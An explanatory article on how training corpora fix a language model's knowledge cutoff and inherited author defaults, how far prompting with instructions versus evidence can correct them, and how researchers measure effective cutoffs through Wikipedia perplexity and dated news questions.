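# Knowledge cutoffs and inherited author bias in language models, and how far prompting corrects them

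## How training text fixes what a model knows and assumes

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. It learns to predict from an enormous collection of existing writing, called its corpus, whose gaps and imbalances carry over into everything the model later produces. The corpus ends at some date, so it contains nothing about later events. Some people also wrote far more of it than others, so the model's descriptions of an ordinary family, meal or opinion lean towards theirs.

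Whether prompting can fix a model's knowledge gap and inherited bias depends on what "fix" means. People who write about these limits often say it cannot, because both come from training and remain whatever a user types, and they are partly right. To see the possible meanings of "fix", one has to know how a model learns from text.

### From corpus to weights

Developers first gather a corpus, and the European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, released that July. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected, licensed material, printed works, chats from users who allowed it, and text that other AI models generated. The text alone comes to more than ten trillion tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones). Developers also discard much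 of what they gather. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety.

Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The program takes a passage from the corpus, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and compares its guess with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts its weights, the many billions of numbers that determine its guesses, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, with θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a text, pretraining looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible over the whole corpus:

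L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The expression after the sum sign is the log of the probability the model gave the real next token, given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, recency or fairness between writers. Suppose 1,000 passages in the corpus share the same opening words, and 900 of them continue with A and 100 with B. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss on these passages is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.9, so the model predicts best when its probabilities match the proportions in the corpus.

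This stage produces a base model, which continues texts but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Google lists three kinds of post-training material: examples of instructions with good responses, data for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and records of which answers people preferred. These texts also have dates and authors, since someone wrote the sample answers and someone judged them. Where another model generated the text, it indirectly reflects that model's own training corpus.

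The developer fixes the cutoff date and authorship of the pretraining text when it finalizes the corpus, before pretraining begins. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reflect that text, and post-training adds a smaller influence from text with its own dates and authors. After the last training run, the weights don't change until the developer trains the model again. The finished model can't look things up in the corpus, although it can reproduce some passages that appeared there many times. When people say that a model "knows" something, they mean that its weights make the right answer probable even when the prompt doesn't supply it.

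### A mayor and a breakfast

In the invented town of Eastmere, Hale was mayor for twelve years, until Lindqvist won the election of March 2026. A developer stops adding text to a language model's training corpus on 30 April. Lindqvist resigns in August and Osei takes over, and the developer releases the model in September.

By April, the web holds twelve years of pages that identify Hale as the mayor, such as council minutes, local news and a report of a ribbon-cutting at the library. It holds a few weeks of pages about Lindqvist and none that identify Osei as the mayor. Pretraining turns these pages into probabilities, and Hale becomes a likely completion of "the mayor of Eastmere is" because so many pages name him. A good model can also use the dates on many pages to learn that Lindqvist's name goes with 2026 and Hale's with earlier years. Post-training may teach it to warn that its information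 could be old. But if a resident asks in September who the mayor is, the model will probably name Lindqvist or Hale, because it never learned that Osei is the mayor.

A model picks up habits less visibly, because hardly anyone writes down what seems normal to them. A food blogger in Ohio posts a pancake recipe without explaining what pancakes are, while an English-language page about idli is likely to open with an explanation that these are steamed rice cakes from South India. Across millions of pages of English text, the word "breakfast" on its own appears near eggs, toast and cereal, while "idli" appears near "South India". The model learns both patterns, so when asked for a story in which a man eats breakfast before work, it tends to serve him eggs. If the story is set in Chennai, the probabilities shift. Post-training can strengthen or weaken this habit, depending on who wrote the sample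 answers and what the raters liked.

The eggs are a default, which is what a model says or assumes when the request doesn't specify. A model's inherited distribution is the mix of periods, languages, places and kinds of writers in its training corpus, as reflected in its defaults. This distribution depends on proportions, so the model does not mention idli first, even though the corpus contained them and the model can describe them well.

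Developers disclose little about those proportions. Anthropic writes that it deliberately included a diverse range of languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton, but doesn't give the share of each. Outside researchers have had to count language shares themselves in corpora open to inspection. Google describes the languages in its training data as "representative of the internet in general", but the mix of languages on the internet is very different from that of the world's population. In *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of the Anthropic summary, AIAL complains that the summary describes the relevant characteristics of the data "either at a high level or not at all".

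### Reported cutoffs in late 2026

A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Many developers publish this date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that models may not be aware of events after their cutoffs and may answer questions about those events inaccurately.

A model always comes out after its knowledge cutoff, because training and testing take time. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and its release began on 3 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of both that model's training data and its "reliable knowledge", and the model came out on 1 September. A newer version does not necessarily have more recent knowledge. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November,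 the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for that model too.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, the cutoff of the older Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that document to 2 September 2026.

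| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 (date of model card) | 5 to 6 months; 19 or more in some domains |

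OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a cutoff of 18 May 2026 and a release date of 17 November, six months later, according to the software directory TrustList (*GPT-6.2 Astra*). The gap was longer for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the EU market in November 2025, ten months after its cutoff.

These gaps are measured at release, and they grow as a model stays in use. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, and by then its knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. In mid-September, Jozefiak (2026) collected release dates and cutoffs for twenty current models for *How Stale Is Your AI?* and found that developers had published a cutoff for only ten of them.

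A single date is also a crude description of a corpus. Jozefiak lists May 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic told the EU that it had collected some of that model's training data as late as July. The company doesn't specify which data. It could be post-training material, which developers gather later, but that is a guess. A crawler can also fetch a page long after someone wrote it. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) points out that a recent crawl can include many outdated pages, so a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge of a given subject best matches, is often earlier than the reported one.

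### Instruction and evidence

After training, a user can ordinarily influence a model only through the prompt. This is all the text the model receives when someone uses it: the question, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and the standing instructions that the developer places in front, known as the system prompt. In the notation used above, training changes the weights θ, while a prompt leaves them unchanged and changes only the text to the right of the bar, on which the model conditions its next prediction.

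A prompt can contain instructions and evidence, and much of the confusion about what prompting can do comes from treating them as the same thing. An instruction tells the model how to answer, such as to be brief, to answer as a doctor would, or to assume the reader lives in Chennai. It adds no facts and can only change which of the patterns already in the weights the model uses. Evidence is information about the world, such as a news article, a table of results or the sentence "Osei became mayor in August". It can give the model information that was not in its training text.

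Real system prompts mix evidence and instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the text the company places before conversations in its own apps supplies up-to-date information and also encourages certain behaviours. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an example from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic had suspended access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff was in May, so its weights held no information about these events. Anthropic therefore wrote the dates into the prompt, adding that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". It followed this evidence with instructions to confirm the events matter-of-factly, leave out personal opinions, and check for newer information when search is available.

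If the dates were deleted and the instructions kept, the model would have very little to confirm. The instruction not to deny the suspension would still show that one happened, because a sentence can provide evidence even when it is phrased as an instruction. Anthropic's additions reach only the users of its own apps, so a developer who connects to the model directly gets the same weights without the notice and has to supply the missing facts.

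Today's date is a borderline case that matters in practice, and Anthropic gives it as an example of what its system prompt supplies. The date is a very small piece of evidence. A model that learned the length of a mayor's term in training can use it to work out that an election must have taken place since its cutoff, but not who won.

### Three claims in one

"Prompting cannot fix this" combines three claims that experiments can test separately: a prompt cannot add what the corpus lacked, remove what the corpus contained, or reweight the corpus by changing whose assumptions come first. The results may well differ, since each claim is about a different relation between the prompt and the weights.

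The Osei example calls for adding evidence to the prompt. One sentence of evidence can get the model to name her as mayor, whereas an instruction will do so only by luck, however cleverly the user words it. Many assistants find such evidence through retrieval, which means searching for documents, often on the web, and placing them in the prompt. It is still unclear whether the model will follow one new sentence against twelve years of pages about Hale, whether it will draw the consequences (Lindqvist no longer signs the permits), and what happens with all the changes that nobody thought to mention.

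Researchers sometimes need to remove the influence of something a model knows. For example, a political scientist may want to know how well a model would have forecast the March 2026 election. She gives it a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if it knew nothing after December 2025, but the weights still hold Lindqvist's victory. The model may never mention the result and still rate Lindqvist's chances suspiciously high. She can easily check whether the answer mentions the result, but checking whether the result influenced the answer requires a comparison, ideally with a model whose corpus ended before the vote.

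The breakfast example is a case of reweighting. The weights already contain both eggs and idli, so the prompt only has to make the model favor the weaker pattern over the stronger one, without adding or removing information. The usual method is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or group. Researchers can compare the answers with survey responses from that country. Even when cultural prompting works completely, it doesn't change the model's default. If a woman in Chennai gets idli only when she names her city, her next conversation will start with eggs again. A company could put the correction in its system prompt so that she doesn't have to, provided it knows where she lives and anticipates that breakfast needs correcting.

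Evidence about one of these claims is therefore little help in judging the others. If someone pastes in an article about Osei and the model then names the right mayor, that shows the model can use a new fact, but it gives no reason to expect that the model could ignore an old one on request.

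## What theory says a prompt can and cannot change

A short proof shows that a prompt cannot add what the corpus lacked, as long as "prompt" means an instruction. The proof compares two imagined worlds that are identical until 30 April 2026, when the developer of the Eastmere model stops collecting text. Lindqvist resigns in August in both worlds, but the new mayor is Osei in one and a councillor called Marsh in the other.

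The proof has three premises. First, the weights depend only on the training text and the training procedure, including its random numbers, so the same text and procedure give the same weights in both worlds. Second, the model's answer depends only on its weights and its prompt, apart from chance when it picks among likely tokens. Third, residents of both Eastmeres type the same instruction. The model must therefore name Osei with the same probability in both worlds, although she is mayor in only one.

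Suppose the model names Osei with probability q and Marsh otherwise, and that a well-informed reader of everything published by April would have given Osei a 70% chance of succeeding Lindqvist. The model's expected accuracy is then 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which has a maximum of 70% at q = 1. An instruction to think carefully may help the model reach 70%, for example by making it recall that Osei was deputy mayor, but no wording can make it more accurate than the best forecast that the earlier text allows.

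The premise that the instructions are identical in both worlds is easy to break without noticing. A person who writes instructions in September already lives in one of the two worlds. If she tries fifty wordings and keeps the one that gets the model to name the right mayor, her counterpart in the other world will keep a different one. Her choice of wording has then added information about who became mayor to the prompt.

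Retrieval breaks the premise that the prompt is the same in both worlds. The instruction "Search the web, then answer" doesn't change, but the search returns a page about Osei in one world and a page about Marsh in the other. The full prompts then differ, so the answers can too. The proof therefore applies to instructions but not to evidence added to the prompt.

Models can also reason from evidence in a prompt. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Bob works at Best Buy, followed by the question of whether he works at an electronics store. A large model can answer by combining the new fact with what it learned about Best Buy in training. The paper describes an attempt to get the same result by training the model on the sentence, but prompting with it almost always worked better.

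### A prompt as evidence about the writer

Changing whose assumptions a model starts from is a different problem, because the weights already hold the pattern the user wants. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential theory of how a prompt brings out such a pattern. To predict a document's next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, which the paper calls the document's concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", OpenAI's GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples point to text that pairs people with nationalities.

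In their theory the prediction is an average over concepts. With a finite list of them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the last factor. This factor is proportional to how common the concept was in the corpus multiplied by how likely the prompt is under that concept.

A concept can be a kind of writer. Suppose a majority group wrote 90% of the text about daily life in a corpus and a minority group wrote 10%. Before the user types anything, the odds are 9 to 1 that the writer belongs to the majority. If a minority writer is 20 times as likely as a majority writer to write the user's prompt, the odds become 20 to 9 for the minority, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

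Suppose idli appears in half of the minority's breakfast scenes and in 1% of the majority's. Without the prompt, the model includes idli 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01). With the prompt, it does so about 35% of the time. That is a large increase, but it falls short of the minority's 50% because the model still assigns a 31% probability to a majority writer. A second clue of the same strength, if independent of the first, raises the probability of a minority writer to 98%. On this account, a user who mentions her city, her street and her grandmother's kitchen should get breakfast scenes closer to the minority's than one who mentions only her city.

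The number 20 is the weak spot, because it depends on who wrote sentences like the prompt in the corpus, and the user can't look that up. A phrase like "people in Chennai eat" may be more common in travel writing than in anything people in Chennai write to each other. A prompt that names a group can then make an outsider's description of that group more probable.

*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) shows the same difficulty with coin flips, where researchers can calculate everything. If you want a model to predict a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a run of flips with 70% heads is not always the best prompt. For example, if every bias was equally common in pretraining, the ideal predicted chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in ten flips then give a prediction of about 67%, while six in eight, which is 75% heads, give exactly 70%.

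### What the Bayesian account rules out

A group absent from the corpus has prior odds of zero, and multiplying them by twenty leaves them at zero. Xie and colleagues saw this in small models they trained on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents. The documents came from five concepts, each with its own pattern of which token tends to follow which. The models identified the right concept from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples, but they failed on prompts from concepts outside the corpus.

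Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out the conditions more generally. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, if the target is a single pattern that had some probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt always exists that makes the model predict it almost perfectly. Mixtures are harder. The researchers trained small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then searched for the best short prompt for two targets:

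- The first target was a coin with a bias of 0.2. Six vectors of numbers, which the researchers tuned and fed to the network in place of flips (a soft prompt), reached the best possible performance. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did.
- The second was an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, with each sequence coming from one of them. No prompt of either sort reached the optimum, while further training of the weights did.

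A company that serves two countries may want something like that mixture, a model that treats both countries as possible and settles on one at the first clue. If the corpus held only two kinds of writers, and one outnumbered the other nine to one, a prompt that the minority was nine times as likely to write would make the two kinds equally probable. But real corpora contain a whole range of writers, and evidence that fits two distant kinds equally well tends to fit those in between better, just as equal numbers of heads and tails fit a fair coin better than one biased either way.

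Researchers dispute how Bayesian real models are. A Bayesian's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it expects to hold after one more observation, so data it only imagines can't move the estimate in a predictable direction. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert beliefs out of language models, cites evidence that language models violate this rule, called the martingale property. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy differed by 10 to 40% depending on the order of the same four examples, whereas simply multiplying independent clues would give the same result in any order.

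Their theorem assumes a model that reproduces its corpus exactly. Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but they list limited data and imperfect training among the reasons a real model may fall short. Later work such as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) extends the theory to several distinct families of tasks, but still uses artificial data. None of this work examines post-training in any depth, though post-training shapes how an assistant responds to "I live in Chennai". The 69% therefore illustrates the direction and rough mechanics of reweighting, but estimating the size of the effect requires tests of how far cultural prompts steer models.

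### When a group wrote little

Even if a prompt leaves no doubt about who is asking, the model still has only what it learned about that group. Suppose half of a group's households eat breakfast before dawn, and the model has to estimate this share from n independent examples in its corpus. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = 0.5. With 10,000 examples it is 0.5 percentage points. With 100 it is 5 points, so an estimate of 42% or 58% would not be unusual. Instructions can't reduce this error because they don't add examples.

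The calculation overstates how much information the corpus contains, because real examples are seldom independent. A hundred pages by one blogger, or a hundred copies of one article, provide little more information than a single page. More examples also do not help if the people who write online differ from those who do not. Ten thousand examples from prosperous English-speaking households give a precise estimate only of what those households do.

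However, a model needn't learn about each group from scratch. It can draw on what it has learned about similar groups, as a statistician does when she pools data from neighbouring districts. This makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards those for similar groups, which is a problem if the user cares about what sets the group apart. A better remedy is to put evidence in the prompt, such as a survey figure, which can replace the estimate altogether. Scarce data therefore limits what a user can get by naming a group much more than what she can get by describing it.

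### Knowledge that stays in the weights

A prompt cannot remove knowledge from a model because it does not change the model's weights. Lindqvist's victory is still in the weights while the model answers, so an instruction to ignore it can only change how the model uses it.

These premises are true, but people often conclude too much from them. Information in the weights doesn't have to affect every answer. The political scientist only needs the forecast that a model with training data ending in December 2025 would give, and the premises don't rule out getting that forecast with a prompt.

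The Bayesian account offers some hope that a prompt can make a model forecast as if it didn't know the result. People who wrote about the race in December 2025 didn't know who would win, so a model that predicts text of that date well should reproduce their uncertainty once the prompt sets the date. But the corpus may contain only a few December pages about Eastmere, and the model then has to fill the gaps with patterns learned partly from later pages. Some pages with an early date also contain later edits. Experiments are needed to show whether these problems make forecasting tests under a prompted cutoff uninformative.

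### What a prefix does to attention

The arguments so far don't depend on how the model turns text into probabilities. Other work examines the inner workings of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its central component is attention, which computes a weighted average of information from all the available words each time the model processes a word. The weights add up to 100%.

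*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what a prompt can do to these shares by studying prefixes. A soft prompt replaces the words of a prompt with freely chosen vectors at the model's input, and a prefix sets such vectors at every layer. A prefix can imitate any text placed before the user's words, so the limits on prefixes also apply to such text, which has further limits of its own.

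Say that in the question "Who signs permits in Eastmere?" the word "permits" gives 60% of its attention to "signs", 30% to "Eastmere" and 10% to "who", ignoring the rest. A prefix can take attention for itself. If it takes half, the words are left with 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same proportions as before. In general, if the prefix takes a share a, the attention layer's output changes from t to

(1 − a) t + a v

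where v comes from the prefix alone when the prefix is a single vector. A prefix can dilute what the layer was going to compute and push it in a fixed direction, but it can't make "permits" attend more to "Eastmere" than to "signs". Further training of the weights can.

Petrov and colleagues then trained very small transformers on lists of digits and tuned prefixes to get new behavior out of them.

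| What the model learned in pretraining | What the prefix had to bring out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks: sorting either way, adding one, adding two | Any one of the four | 90 to 98% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding one | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

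Retraining the weights brought accuracy on descending order to 85%. For the counting task, a small adjustment to the weights reached 92%, while a prefix with exactly as many adjustable numbers got 0%, so the prefix didn't fail because it was too small. The researchers concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a wholly new one, and that prompts don't destroy existing skills. They argue that when a cleverly worded prompt gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do, the developer has masked the behavior, not removed it. This supports the premise that a model still has its knowledge after being told to forget it.

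The proof about unchanged proportions assumes a single attention layer whose input from the user's words stays the same, as it does in a model's first layer. In deeper layers, a prefix can alter the proportions through its effect on earlier layers, although less freely than retraining can. The proof also doesn't cover instructions that come after the text they refer to. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used toy models.

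They had predicted that models would fail to translate into a language absent from pretraining, even with many translated sentences in the prompt, but this has not held up. Two years later, Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), described tests on Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book. Large commercial models came close to human performance when researchers put parts of the book into the prompt, and later work found that the models had relied on its translated examples more than on its grammar explanations. Large models may already have the skill of reusing pieces of translated sentences. A model trained on trillions of words can combine existing skills to do a task that would require a new skill from a toy sorting model.

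### A prompt that could do anything

By then Petrov had also helped prove a result that appears to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that there is a transformer with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given a suitable prefix. A single attention head is enough when the input is one vector, and T + 2 layers are enough for a sequence of T inputs.

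The construction works like a table of values. Each vector in the prefix holds a location and the target function's value there. The transformer compares its input with all the locations, gives most attention to the nearest, and outputs an average of their values. With enough entries, the output is as precise as required for any input. Petrov explains in the thesis that this doesn't conflict with the 2023 result, because the user's words only have to attend to the prefix and never have to attend differently to each other.

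The researchers chose this "pretrained" transformer's weights by hand instead of training it, and they write that such weights are unlikely to arise from real data. The table may also have to be extremely long. The proof guarantees that a length growing like (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²) is enough, where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie. In the smallest case the theorem covers, m = 8, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies that length by a number with 114 digits. A tighter proof might reduce this. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses much shorter prompts by building an unusual mathematical function into the transformer's first layer, which again means designing the model to suit the proof.

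More fundamentally, universality doesn't help the instruction-writer in Eastmere because the values in the table are the right answers, and whoever writes the prefix has to know them already. In the world where Marsh became mayor, the prefix would have to be different. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if it gets the right soft prompt. A network with random weights has learned nothing from any corpus, so whatever it gets right about the target has to come from the prompt. These theorems show how much evidence a prompt can carry, but not what an instruction can draw out of a trained model.

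In the thesis, Petrov calls it an open question whether models trained on internet text are universal in this sense. *Ask, and it shall be given* also leaves this question open. It proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt, but the proof again constructs the transformer instead of using one trained on text.

### Ordinary words

Typed prompts have to be made of words, which are less flexible than vectors. The 2023 paper has a simple counting argument for this. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V one-token prompts, but there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten prompts for ten billion possible assignments.

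The same counting argument applies to new facts. Suppose 10,000 yes-or-no facts have changed unpredictably since a model's cutoff. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a user needs prompts of at least about 670 tokens to be able to correct it for any combination of changes, and far longer prompts in plain English.

A December 2025 review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, described the power of prompting to approximate discrete functions as unexplored. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, for some sets of questions, text prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers.

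Finding a good prompt can also be hard. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can achieve a given accuracy is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof concerns worst-case transformers, though, and telling an ordinary assistant "Osei became mayor in August" requires no search. The result matters more to someone looking for wording that will make a model reason like a person from Chennai, because she can't be sure that such wording exists or count on a fast method that always finds it.

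In their analysis, a prompt much shorter than the answer it should produce will probably not help, because its influence fades over the later part of the output. A much longer prompt tends to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to different questions. They recommend making the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They also proved that a prompt's success on test questions carries over to new ones only if the number of test questions exceeds, roughly, the prompt's length in tokens. For example, a company that refines a 500-token cultural instruction on fifty questions about food has no guarantee that it will help with a new one.

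## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

The proof about Eastmere assumed that the corpus stopped cleanly on 30 April 2026. Real corpora cover some subjects up to a later date than others, so a model can be current on one subject and years behind on another, even if its developer reports a single cutoff date.

If a prompt can't add what the corpus lacked, anyone who wants to fill the gap with evidence has to know where it begins. An assistant told to search the web only for events after its reported cutoff will answer questions about everything earlier from its weights, even on subjects where the weights are years out of date. Researchers have tried to find where a model's knowledge actually ends mainly by measuring how well it predicts text from known dates and by asking it questions tied to particular dates.

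### Old versions of Wikipedia pages

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its pages, and Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used them to find effective cutoffs. If a model learned mostly from the 2019 version of the page on Liverpool, it should predict the 2019 wording better than the 2022 wording. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

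Inside the exponential is the same loss that pretraining makes small, averaged over the n tokens of one text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number means a better prediction. The method has five steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and download one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
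2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, because a page sometimes turns into a mere redirect for a month and distorts the average.
4. Rescale each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, since raw perplexities aren't comparable between models.
5. Find the month with the lowest value. That month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

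The researchers could check the method on models with public training corpora. One such corpus, the Pile, contains Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and all three groups of models trained on it had their lowest perplexity for that month. Smaller models gave bumpier curves with the same low point. Newspapers don't usually rewrite last year's stories, so the sign of a cutoff in news articles is a rise in perplexity. On New York Times articles sorted by month, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end.

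For RedPajama, a newer set of models, the dates matched much less closely. Its corpus included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted the versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

### Why the effective cutoff lags

To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues searched the corpora for texts resembling their Wikipedia pages and matched each text to the closest monthly version of the page. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's corpus matched versions from before 2023. Most of it came from general web crawls, which contain a lot of old text even when the crawl is recent.

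*May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Vaughan, 2026) reports that Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages between 8 and 21 May 2026, including 668 million at addresses it had never visited before. The other 69% were at addresses it already knew. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the text is stale, since a revisited page may have changed the day before and a new address may hold an old article. But a developer who adds the May 2026 crawl to a corpus is adding text from many different years.

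The other cause is incomplete de-duplication. Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters miss many near-copies and even some exact ones. In one corpus, two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty survived because their footnote numbers differed. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the copies came from sites that republish it. RedPajama's web text held ten identical copies of an article on the actor Adam Sandler.

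A model's probabilities follow the proportions in its corpus, so if the corpus has nine old copies of a page that names Hale as mayor and one new copy that names Lindqvist, the model gives Hale the higher probability.

A comparison within the Pile supports this explanation. Its makers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. When researchers trained the Pythia models on a de-duplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. De-duplication can thus make a model's knowledge older if it removes extra copies of recent text.

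An effective cutoff in this sense is the date of the version that a model predicts best on average. A model may also have learned later facts, so one that best fits the Wikipedia of 2019 may still know plenty about 2022. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a measure other than perplexity. It dates a model by the first year for which the model rates "is" or "will" as more likely than "was" after a phrase like "In 2024 there".

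### Questions about the news

Calculating perplexity requires the probability that a model gives to each token of a text the researcher supplies. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these probabilities, but they do let anyone ask the models questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a test that needs only a model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

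The language model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with two human raters' scores. An algorithm then looked for breaks, meaning dates at which the average score shifts to a new level.

xAI's Grok-4 came close to the textbook picture, averaging 1.67 until its reported cutoff of November 2024 and then falling steeply. Many other models declined in stages. Anthropic reports a January 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

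Pęzik and colleagues call such stages partial cutoffs and suggest that they may reflect separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but eleven models from nine companies have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training within a week of each other. Perhaps the questions get harder from that point on, or the companies all relied on a source of web text that has less material from then on. The final breaks vary much more between models, so they are better evidence about each model's own training.

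The point where a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject of the questions. Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the last break on the news questions is in September 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same model on American financial data such as monthly inflation and closing share prices. The model had to choose among a few candidate values, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the middle of 2021, ten quarters before the reported cutoff. It was weak on these figures overall (43% correct, against about 27% for guessing), so slightly thinner coverage in the training data would be enough to reduce it to guessing. GPT-5, which answered 76% correctly, kept its accuracy up to its reported cutoff in September 2024.

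In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) covered more recent models. He asked each model 20 times which way the market had moved in a given month, and set the cutoff at the last month for which the model recalled an outcome in more than 10% of its answers. Seven of the models he could date this way had an official cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of them, including GPT-5.5 (June instead of December 2025) and Claude Sonnet 5, the same for one, and a month later for the other.

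Claude Haiku 4.5 has three different cutoff dates. Anthropic trained it on data up to July 2025 but described its knowledge as reliable only up to February 2025, and Jia used questions to estimate a cutoff of October 2024. His estimates are somewhat imprecise, since changing the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of answers, shifted one model's estimated cutoff by four months.

### Asking the model for its own cutoff

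It would be easier to ask a model when its training data ends. Pęzik and colleagues did so and compared the replies with the developers' dates and their own measurements, of which these are a few:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
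| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model can't look up its cutoff because its weights contain no list of the documents in the corpus or their dates. Developers also tend to announce a cutoff after closing the corpus, so the corpus doesn't include the announcement. Unless post-training or the prompt supplies the date, the model has to produce a likely-sounding one from patterns in older text.

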